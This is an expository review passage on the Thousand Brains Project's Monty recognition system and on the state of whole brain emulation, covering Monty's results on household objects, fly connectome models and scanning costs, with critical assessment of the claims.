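The sensor could be on any of the stored points, so the module starts a hypothesis at each. It then calculates how the object must be turned for the stored surface at that point to line up with the sensed surface:

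rotation = sensed orientation × (stored orientation)⁻¹

More than one rotation usually fits, because a direction of curvature is a line that can be read either way. A flat surface does not curve in any direction, so even more rotations fit. Because Monty calculates rotations instead of choosing from a fixed set, it can recognise an object at an angle it has never seen.

Now the sensor moves 2 centimetres up. If the object is an upright can and the sensor was 5 centimetres above its base, the sensor should now be at 7 centimetres, still on the wall. If the can is upside down, the sensor should have moved from 5 centimetres to 3, also on the wall. Both hypotheses fit what the sensor finds. But if the can is upright and the sensor was at 9 centimetres, it should now be at 11, above the top of the can, where the model has no points, so that hypothesis loses evidence.

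At every step, the module compares the new input with the stored points near each hypothesised location and adjusts the score:

change in evidence = match of surface orientation + match of other features

Only the first term can be negative, so a surface that faces the wrong way counts against a hypothesis, while the wrong colour counts neither for nor against it. Leadholm and colleagues designed it this way because people identify things mainly by shape and can recognise a heart symbol in any colour.

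Further movements along the wall support the mug and the can about equally. The module can use its models to choose a more informative movement than random ones, which might find the handle only eventually. It aligns the models of the two most likely objects in the same space and looks for the point on the more likely object that is farthest from the surface of the other. If the mug is more likely, that point is the outer edge of its handle, 3 centimetres from the can, since most of the mug's wall coincides with the can's. The module then signals the motor system to move the sensor there. If the can is more likely, the best target is the middle of its lid, about 4 centimetres from the rim of the open mug.

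If the sensor finds the handle, the hypotheses that the object is a can place the sensor 3 centimetres outside the can, and their scores fall. The module stops when its best hypothesis leads all others by more than a set threshold. If that has not happened after 500 steps, it stops anyway and answers with its best hypothesis.

A plain can looks the same however far it has turned about its axis, so many rotations stay tied. When all the tied hypotheses belong to one object and have hardly changed for five steps, the module reports that the object is symmetrical and stops.

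Voting can make the movement unnecessary. Suppose a second learning module has its sensor on the handle, 3 centimetres farther out. The first module adds the distance and direction between the two sensors to each of its likely locations and sends the results as votes. Its mug hypotheses with the right rotation put the second sensor on the handle, while its can hypotheses put it in empty air and so support none of the second module's hypotheses. Numenta's 2017 simulation of voting did not use the distance between sensors.

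Roboticists use a similar method, the particle filter, to find a robot's position on a map. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and cite a 2014 system that used a particle filter to recognise objects in a humanoid robot's hand. That system compared large flat images, whereas Monty compares single points in three dimensions. Still, engineers had reached much of this design without a theory of the neocortex, so it is hard to say how much of Monty's performance comes from the biology.

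### Results on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues trained and tested Monty in a simulator on the YCB objects, a standard robotics set of 77 household items. Random guessing would identify the right object 1.3% of the time.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Same rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
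| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations and noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors of about 2 millimetres in the sensed locations and 2 degrees in the surface directions. Monty had not trained with noise, so its tolerance comes from the method. A small error in one location barely changes the overall shape that the module is matching.

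With blue surfaces, Monty still identified nearly three quarters of the objects, which is good evidence that its models capture shape. But removing the colours lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, so Monty relies on colour more than the emphasis on shape suggests. In another test, the researchers compared the evidence that Monty gathered for ten objects. The objects fell into the groups a person would choose, with cutlery, boxes and cups each together, and a yellow cup ended up far from a mostly yellow sugar box.

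The rotation errors are somewhat flattering because, when Monty outputs several tied rotations, the researchers measure the error from the one closest to the truth. They defend this by showing that an object's model looks almost the same in all the tied rotations, which seems right for a can or a bowl.

Choosing movements by comparing hypotheses helped only a little. With the fingertip-like agent, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Following an object's curves was enough for most objects in this set, though the researchers expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks. Voting had a larger effect on speed. As the researchers added learning modules, Monty needed far fewer steps, while accuracy stayed about the same.

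Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, partially checked Monty's performance from outside the project by moving its tests to a different simulator. The code worked, with slightly lower accuracy. With known rotations, Monty identified the object in 220 of 231 trials (95%), compared with the 98.3% that the project publishes for its current version. With random rotations and noise, it was right in 201 or 202 trials (87%).

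### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers (ViTs), deep networks that treat an image as a sequence of small patches. To make the comparison fairer, they kept Monty's camera in one place so neither system could look behind an object. Both learned from the same 14 rotations of each object. The ViTs received whole images with depth data and had to output the object's name and rotation.

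After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of the objects in new rotations, while a ViT trained from scratch identified about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. Only a ViT already trained on 14 million labelled photographs learned to name the objects as quickly. That network still struggled to estimate rotations, and the researchers often could not get it to improve with fewer than 32 views per object. Monty's rotation estimates were also imprecise in this test, with a mean error of 46 degrees after eight views.

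They then taught both systems the objects one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the 77 objects, as similar ones began to interfere with each other. The ViT forgot old objects as it learned new ones. This is an advantage for Monty, but its design almost guarantees it. Each object has its own store, and the program supplies the object's name, so new points cannot overwrite those of other objects. The ViT was at a particular disadvantage, since a network learns to tell classes apart by seeing them together. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning and did not try techniques that limit forgetting, such as mixing stored examples of old classes into the new training data.

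Monty avoids forgetting while storing far fewer numbers than the ViT, even though it keeps adding points as it learns. Leadholm and colleagues report that it stored about 4 million numbers after learning all 77 objects, compared with the ViT's 86 million weights.

Monty used about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations in training than the ViT that matched its accuracy. Nearly all of that difference comes from the ViT's pretraining on photographs. The researchers estimated the computation for 90 passes through 14 million images, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Adapting the network to the household objects took 25 passes through 1,078 images, or about 27,000 presentations. If one counts only the adaptation, Monty's advantage falls to roughly 11,000-fold. That is still large, and Monty had no pretraining. But the same pretrained network can be used for thousands of other tasks,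 so counting all of its pretraining against this one overstates the saving.

In the paper, the researchers say that their main purpose was not to argue that Monty is superior to all learning systems. The Thousand Brains Project made a bolder claim in *Major Milestone Alert*, the forum post announcing the paper, which said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". It did on this task, with this little data, but the ViTs were general image classifiers with a new output layer, not systems built to estimate poses.

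BOP, a benchmark for estimating the poses of objects, ranks pose-estimation systems on a subset of the YCB objects. The leading entry, from December 2024, has an average recall of 0.938 and takes about half a second per image. Its score is not comparable to Monty's, because the BOP systems work on real photographs of cluttered scenes and receive finished models of the objects in advance. Testing Monty and these systems on the same task would give a better idea of how Monty ranks than comparing it with ViTs does.

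### What the tests made easy

The simulator presented one object at a time against an empty background, with exact depth readings unless the researchers added noise. A real depth camera has trouble with shiny and transparent surfaces, and a real room is full of objects that hide one another. The simulator also let the sensor jump to any point set by a learning module, while a robot arm would have to find a path there.

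A larger gap is that Monty was given the name and rotation of each object it learned. Hawkins described machines that learn from experience, and an animal receives no precise rotation matrix for each new object it meets. Monty can learn without labels by first trying to recognise what it is sensing, but Leadholm and colleagues did not test this. Errors would matter more in that setting, because a module that mistook one cup for another would add the new points to the wrong model, and every later recognition would depend on the corrupted version.

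The computing needed to recognize an object also grows in proportion to the number of known objects, because the module begins with hypotheses about all of them, though it stops updating those that fall far behind the leading one. At that rate, a system that knew 10,000 objects would need about 130 times as much computing per recognition as one that knew 77. Leadholm and colleagues hope that future versions will merge similar models and share parts between objects.

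Monty did well on the number of arithmetic operations it used for recognition, and it used even fewer when it could move around the object. Fewer operations do not necessarily make recognition faster. In a forum thread, *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*, a user reported that Monty took 3 to 5 seconds for each YCB object and 30 to 40 seconds for a handwritten character, and wanted it to be at least 10 to 20 times faster. The user suspected a mistake in the setup for characters. Much of the work in each step is finding the stored points nearest to each hypothesised location. A developer replied that the team had tried several other search methods and found none faster.

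### Scenes with several objects

In the 2025 experiments, Monty began each test with a fresh list of hypotheses, so it never had to detect a change of object. In a room, the sensor can slide from a mug to the plate beside it without warning. The version of Monty that Goria describes should handle this better, because it tracks how fast each hypothesis has gained evidence over recent steps and deletes those that have stalled. If even the best one has stalled, it adds new hypotheses about every known object for a few steps, which is called a sampling burst.

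If the sensor moved from the mug to a plate, the mug hypotheses would stop fitting the input, and a burst would let the module add hypotheses about the plate. The idea comes from the bursting minicolumns of HTM, and is one of the few mechanisms from Numenta's neuron models still recognisable in Monty.

A related problem is how to learn from empty space. Finding no handle where a mug should have one is useful evidence, but in the 2025 system the distant agent reversed any random move that took it off the object. The Thousand Brains Project lists "Off Object Observations" among its team discussions for December 2025.

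### Objects made of other objects

Monty's message format suits the arrangement that Hawkins and colleagues propose for a logo on a cup. One learning module can send the logo's identity and pose to another, which stores the logo as it would store a colour. Leadholm and colleagues did not test such arrangements, and the project needed suitable objects before it could test them.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes a set of common objects, such as mugs and bowls, with logos on them. Monty can learn the logo and the mug separately, then has to find both when they appear together. Some possible cases are deliberately awkward, such as a logo with a right-angled bend half-way along. The project has built a first data set for these tests. For whole scenes, it plans dinner tables with modern or medieval cutlery, some laid normally and some with everything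 lined up in a row, to test whether Monty can recognise an arrangement as well as its pieces. It also wants Monty to discover parts by itself, as people see a bird's wing as a part even if they have never seen a wing on its own.

Scoring these tests is harder than scoring how well Monty recognizes single objects. If one module reports a logo and another a mug, both can be right, but a single label for the whole object would mark one of them wrong. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations* (2025), the team discussed how to score several modules at once. A month later, in *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025), they considered using prediction error, which needs no labels. They also looked at Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and found it a difficult test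 bed.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026) records a January 2026 discussion about whether to publish a paper on this work or spend the time developing Monty further. The argument for composition is strong in theory. A system that knows a logo should not have to relearn it on every mug, and sharing parts would also slow the growth in the computation needed for recognition.

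### Objects that move

Monty's models are rigid and static, so they cannot represent a lid that swings open or a bottle that is heavier at one end. Through the second half of 2025, the project's team worked on a proposal for representing behaviours such as the lid's opening. It treats a behaviour as a sequence of changes at particular locations. The sequence would have its own reference frame and columns, separate from any particular object, so a module that had learned how a hinge opens could apply this to a new box. To Goria's knowledge, nobody had implemented the proposal by November 2026.

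Goria has added another kind of motion to Monty, based on rigid-body physics. Each stored object gets a mass distribution as well as a shape. When an object flies through the air, the program calculates how it should move under each hypothesis and adjusts the evidence accordingly. Goria tested this on four simulated boxes with identical surfaces and a heavy ball hidden in a different place in each. Touch and vision can't distinguish them, so ordinary Monty scored 25%, the same as guessing.

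After watching three throws, the extended Monty identified the right box in 79% of trials. A separate physics program, which read Monty's list of hypotheses once and then ranked them, was right in 68%. The scores were almost the same, 78% and 68%, for versions of seven household objects with hidden weights. So motion can help identify an object, and a list of hypotheses about identity and rotation is a convenient place to use that information.

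The experiment gives less support to the idea that physics must be built into the recognition system. When the separate program reread the list after every throw, it scored 84% on the boxes and 77% on the household objects, scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the built-in version. It also needed about 240 simulated throws per trial, while the built-in version needed about 50,000.

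In a second experiment, Goria did not tell the program that there were four kinds of box. The program found the right number as the throws came in, but mixed up which throws belonged to which box. It had to go back over the stored data to sort them correctly. It failed with the mustard bottle, finding nine kinds where there were four. The hidden weights shifted the bottle's balance by only a few millimetres, too little for the program to measure reliably from a few throws.

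All of this uses the textbook equations of mechanics, which Goria wrote into the program. It is a hypothesis that the neocortex does something similar. Because the white paper's rule lets developers replace a biological mechanism with an engineering one, they can also add parts, such as these equations, that have no known counterpart in the cortex.

### Out of the simulator

The Thousand Brains Project's account of Monty's history also covers tests in the real world, a robot hackathon and work with ultrasound. Leadholm and colleagues list medical ultrasound in places with few resources, agricultural pest control and maintenance of renewable-energy equipment as possible uses. Ultrasound seems to suit Monty because the probe shows only a thin slice of the body at a time and the operator builds up a picture by moving it, which is how Monty learns everything. The ultrasound work does not seem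 to have produced published accuracy figures yet. It will also be a hard test of models made of points on rigid surfaces, because organs differ from one person to the next and change shape when pressed.

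## How brain emulation works and how far it has got

Supporters of brain emulation want to copy what the neurons of a particular brain do, and they expect the copy to be intelligent as a result. Unlike Monty's developers, they can't swap biology for engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a two-day workshop at Oxford. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) checked how far researchers had got with those steps.

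### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom start from a distinction that computer scientists make. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. Suppose the state of a brain at time t is x(t). It changes by a rule f, which depends on the input I, and it produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

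A program simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if its states also change by the same rule as the brain's, even if they are labelled differently. Nobody could meet this standard strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial errors then grow until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise, since the copy would then do something the original might have done.

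Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

To build an emulation, researchers first preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of 5 nanometres and the slices would need to be 50 nanometres thick. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, producing a map of the neurons and their connections called a connectome.

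The next step, which Sandberg and Bostrom call translation, is the hardest. Researchers have to work out, mostly from each cell's appearance, how it behaves, for instance how easily it fires and how strongly each synapse affects it. They can then run the model on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected commercial demand to drive the development of sufficiently powerful computers, whereas hardly anyone outside the field had a reason to pay for work on deducing a neuron's function from an image of it. Their expectation has held up well. The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main bottleneck.

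To emulate a brain, researchers need a list of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, but not the full understanding that Hawkins thought necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers need some theory to decide which data matter, and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test the result.

They also describe different levels of success. At the lower end, an emulation only has to produce basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An emulation of an individual must resemble that one brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. They suggest that a good test of this is to train a snail or an insect, scan its brain and see whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

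### How much detail is enough

Nobody can model every atom in a brain, so emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means there is a scale below which modellers can ignore the details. For example, you can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits without modelling the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water has no such scale, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain has none either, emulation is impossible in practice.

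The roadmap divides possible models into eleven levels, each more detailed than the one before. The first two describe whole modules and regions and leave out neurons.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in separate compartments of each neuron |
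| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and where they lie in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum effects |

A level 4 neuron is usually modelled as a single point that adds up its inputs. At level 5, the modeller divides the dendrites and axon into compartments and calculates the voltage in each, so that a branch can produce its own spike, as real dendrites do. Levels further down the table take far more computing power and data, but the data are simpler, the physics is better understood, and the modeller needs to understand much less about what the tissue does.

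Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop, and most participants guessed that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9. The experiments that could replace these guesses have not yet been done. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail a central unresolved question. They list details that may or may not matter: gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), particular proteins, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

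Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision, so small disturbances sometimes change behaviour. But brains work despite constant molecular noise, which suggests that much of the fine detail averages out.

### Typical tissue instead of a particular brain

The best-known attempt to simulate cortex in detail is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005. It skipped the scanning step. In 2015, his team published a level 5 model of a small block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the region that handles touch.

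The model has 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes. As *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* explains, an algorithm connected the neurons by finding where axons passed close to dendrites, then adjusting the result to match biological measurements, such as how many synapses one neuron usually makes on another. The researchers could generate any number of versions of the circuit this way, and the paper analyses seven. All are statistically typical of young rats, but none copies the wiring of a particular rat, so none could contain anything a rat had learned. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the model is a simulation, however detailed its neurons are.

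Markram's team reported that its model reproduced a range of earlier experiments on brain slices and living animals without retuning for each one. The model also switched between synchronised and independent firing as the simulated calcium level changed. This is decent evidence that the team's inventory of cells and connections was roughly right. It doesn't show that the detail was necessary, because a much simpler circuit might have done the same.

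The project's later model raised that doubt again. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its structure in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its activity in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a block of the model with 211,712 neurons in 2.4 cubic millimetres. Even in a block that size, the neurons lack most of their synapses, since most inputs to a piece of cortex come from outside it. To make up for this, the researchers injected random noise into every cell body and set its strength so that the network fired at realistic rates and responded realistically to a touch on the whiskers. Those features of the network's activity therefore come partly from this tuning. The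 journal's reviewers judged the findings about its activity solid, but thought the researchers could probably have got them from a much smaller part of the model.

The European Union put far more money into the same approach when it launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with about €1 billion over ten years. The project's most prominent aim was to simulate rodent and human brains. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recalls that Markram had told a TED audience in 2009 that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak to them in ten years. Neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project in open letters, and by 2015 it had removed Markram from its leadership and shifted part of its effort to shared databases and software.

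Mineault blames the management of a consortium of more than a hundred institutions, but thinks the purely computational approach was a deeper mistake. Many of the tools needed to measure the details used in the simulations didn't exist yet, and the project never planned to collect those measurements itself. In the same years, the Allen Institute in Seattle set out to catalogue the mouse brain's cell types, connections and responses, and it delivered the data it had promised.

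The Human Brain Project's failure is weaker evidence against emulation than critics often suppose, because the project never scanned a brain and tried to run the result. The failure does show that adding biological detail to a model helps little when nobody has measured that detail.

In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications ran the largest simulation of this kind so far on the Fugaku supercomputer. It modeled the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They too assembled their model from databases of typical cells and connections. The run showed that a computer can simulate a mammal's cortex at level 5, which was uncertain in 2008, but it couldn't show that the model behaves like a mouse.

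Some engineers have built special hardware for such models. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explains the principles behind SpiNNaker, the university's million-processor machine. An ordinary computer keeps moving data between its memory and its processor, which uses energy. A neuromorphic machine stores data next to the processors that use it, and its processors stay idle until a spike arrives. This suits brain models because most neurons are silent at any moment. Researchers use such machines both to simulate neural tissue and to run AI more efficiently. The machines make an emulation more efficient to run but don't help with scanning or translation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has been moving towards ordinary graphics processors (GPUs).

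### Predicting what a fly will do

The strongest results have come from the fruit fly, which has a much smaller brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreaders had spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a running model, which they describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple version of level 4. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting value, moves up or down when a spike arrives, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. The effect of a spike from neuron j on neuron i is

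strength(i, j) = W × sign(j) × number of synapses from j to i

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The researchers inferred this from the neurotransmitter the neuron seems to use. W is one constant for the whole brain. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team found W by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold, delay and other settings.

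The model works surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this in live flies by switching neurons on with light. Activating the model's touch-sensing neurons set off the small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

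Srinivas Turaga, Jakob Macke and their colleagues filled in the missing values more carefully for the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a connectome and trained the rest of the model to detect motion. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the model's activity agreed almost entirely with 26 studies of living flies, and it identified the T4 and T5 cells, which biologists already knew to detect motion. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes another model, by Gizem Özdil and colleagues, which identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would stop a fly grooming, and activating that type in live flies stopped grooming almost at once.

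Predictions confirmed in live animals are better evidence than a realistic-looking simulation, and these show that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour. But they cover short, mostly innate responses. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes function much more in the mammalian cortex. Predicting behaviour from wiring alone could therefore work far worse for the neocortex, which is the part of the brain that interests Hawkins.

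### What a connectome leaves out

Counting synapses is only a substitute for measuring their strength. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is, but reveals little about its receptors or about the ion channels that determine how easily a cell fires. Shiu worked around this with a single constant, assuming that every synapse in the fly's brain has the same strength.

A connectome also leaves out the brain's chemical state. Hormones and neuromodulators alter how neurons respond, which changes the behaviour of whole circuits. This is why a hungry fly and a full one respond differently to sugar, even though their wiring may be the same. There are hundreds of these chemicals, and biologists can track only a few of them in a living brain.

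The third omission is learning. A connectome records the synapses at the moment of death, but not the rules by which they change. The synapse strengths in Shiu's model are fixed, so his simulated fly can't learn that a smell predicts sugar. A full emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's standards would have to learn as the animal does.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much these gaps matter. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. They now have about ten connectomes of it, and models with simulated bodies reproduce some of its behaviours. But when Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of worms, flies, fish, mice and humans on ten features, no model scored highly on all ten.

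Recording from live neurons could supply some of the missing values. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow, but it is too slow to catch every spike. The most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Even a complete recording might not be enough, because many different combinations of connection strengths can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to switch individual neurons on and off, watch how the others respond, and then map the same animal's brain. If researchers learn from this to infer function from structure in small animals, they could apply the method to brains too large to record in full.

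Expansion microscopy would also help. It swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it preserves labels that identify particular proteins. Researchers could then estimate a synapse's strength from its molecules instead of assuming it.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats, beside a display of its brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more cautious claims. Eon's team included Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report.

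Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the body touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain to its body, and turns their activity into commands such as "forward", "turn" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds and the cycle repeats.

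The leg movements come from controllers that other researchers had trained to copy real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this job, and Eon's model includes none of them. Eon also acknowledges that the visual activity in the video hardly affects the behaviour, and that its team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

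*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. This seems right. Eon could have tested it by scrambling the wiring to see whether the behaviour changed, but its account includes no such control. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as is any model with some real wiring.

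Lifelike movement is easy to produce without a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how Turaga's group had already made a virtual fly walk and fly realistically by training an ordinary artificial network on recordings of real flies. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly's body to a simulated worm's brain. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, left the worm's wiring unchanged, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs.

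The chimera walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected brain would have done equally well. They don't report trying one, but the result would hardly matter, because good behaviour isn't evidence for a brain model when a trained network connects the brain to the body.

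In September 2026, Janelia and Google released version 1.0 of a connectome of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, so in principle modellers can now follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that drive the leg muscles without borrowed controllers. Janelia expects it to help explain why male and female flies mate and fight differently. Programmers quickly used it to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, TechSpot reported. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, for example, was overtrained on one song and makes little use of what it sees.

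One hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), runs all 166,700 neurons on a consumer graphics card at 1.46 times real-time speed. Computing power is no longer an obstacle for an animal this size, at least with simple neuron models.

### From flies to mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating them all as simple neurons, or as neurons with a few compartments, would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single leading GPU is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. The model would therefore need four to seven GPUs, which would have to exchange spikes very quickly.

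Mapping a mouse brain is much harder. The largest piece densely reconstructed so far, by the MICrONS programme, is a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for five years. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Newer AI tracing makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think proofreading a cubic-millimetre block now costs about as much as imaging it. If that held for the whole brain, the total would be nearer half a billion dollars.

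Recording neural activity is harder to scale up than imaging tissue, because it has to be done while the brain is alive, whereas fixed tissue can be imaged years later. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons. Researchers will have to infer the behaviour of nearly all the cells in a mouse brain, and an even larger share in a human brain, from their structure. They have not yet validated this method in a worm.

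The 2025 report's website suggests that faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so these dates depend on money and recruitment as well as science.

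## Extracting principles compared with emulating the brain

Numenta's researchers mostly work from other people's published experiments. To build HTM, they needed to know roughly what share of cells is active at once, how many neighbouring synapses trigger a dendrite, and which cells in a region receive the same input. These facts could come from rats, cats or monkeys, and rough values were good enough. For example, a dendrite threshold between nine and 20 gives reliable recognition, so they didn't have to measure the threshold of a particular cell.

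Emulating a brain requires the values for every cell in that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scale that runs from pure simulation to emulation. At the demanding end, a model has a complete connectome with verified synapses, many types of cell, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting neuromodulators, and microsecond time resolution. Even a model with all of these might match the original brain poorly.

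The Blue Brain Project lies somewhere between the two strategies, since its model is as detailed as an emulation but does not copy any particular brain. Its *FAQ* explains that experimenters cannot map every detail of a brain, because a human brain has up to 1,000 trillion synapses and more than 100,000 types of protein.

### How much anyone has to understand

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals from knowing why it is organised as it is. Emulating the brain requires only the first. If the brain uses rhythms to bind features into one percept, and these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct copy will produce them even if its builders do not know what they are for. Hawkins has to find out why the cortex is organised as it is, because he does not intend to copy its neurons.

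The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people, argues that how the brain processes signals should be fairly easy to isolate. Brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely insulated from the rest of its chemistry. He points out that engineers have already built working artificial ears and eyes. But a cochlear implant sends a crude signal to a living brain, which learns to interpret it, so it is weaker evidence that engineers could replace the part that learns.

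Byrnes quotes this argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* and disagrees with it. One of his examples is a group of neurons that release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes while an animal suckles its young. Someone who wants only the function can write a line of code that releases a pulse at those times. Researchers took about two decades to reproduce the pulses from the properties of the cells, although they knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Their 2008 model had to include the release of chemicals from the cells' dendrites, which are inputs in the textbook picture.

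Another example is that an animal develops an aversion to a food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it. A new taste sets off two chemical processes in certain cortical neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who recorded how those neurons respond to the previous few seconds of input would get data that made no sense.

Byrnes also doubts that emulating the brain without understanding why it works as it does would save much effort. He thinks the brain can contain at most a few thousand separate functional mechanisms, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. An emulator may have to measure just as many odd kinds of neuron and synapse. Hawkins hopes the neocortex has far fewer mechanisms, but his hope depends on Mountcastle's premise.

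Some supporters of emulation have also come to see understanding the brain as necessary. Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation" and co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, a volunteer organisation that promotes it, used to stress that a sufficiently good scan would make understanding unnecessary. He later called that a bit naive. Researchers need to know how the human hippocampus works in general before they can check whether a model of one person's hippocampus matches the original.

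### Knowing when it has worked

Researchers emulating a brain can at least compare the copy with the original. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a test in which a program receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a young zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The score is the average error per neuron. They also discuss an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real one's. The animal could pass however it worked inside, so this would be a reasonable test for Numenta's kind of machine but a poor one for an emulation.

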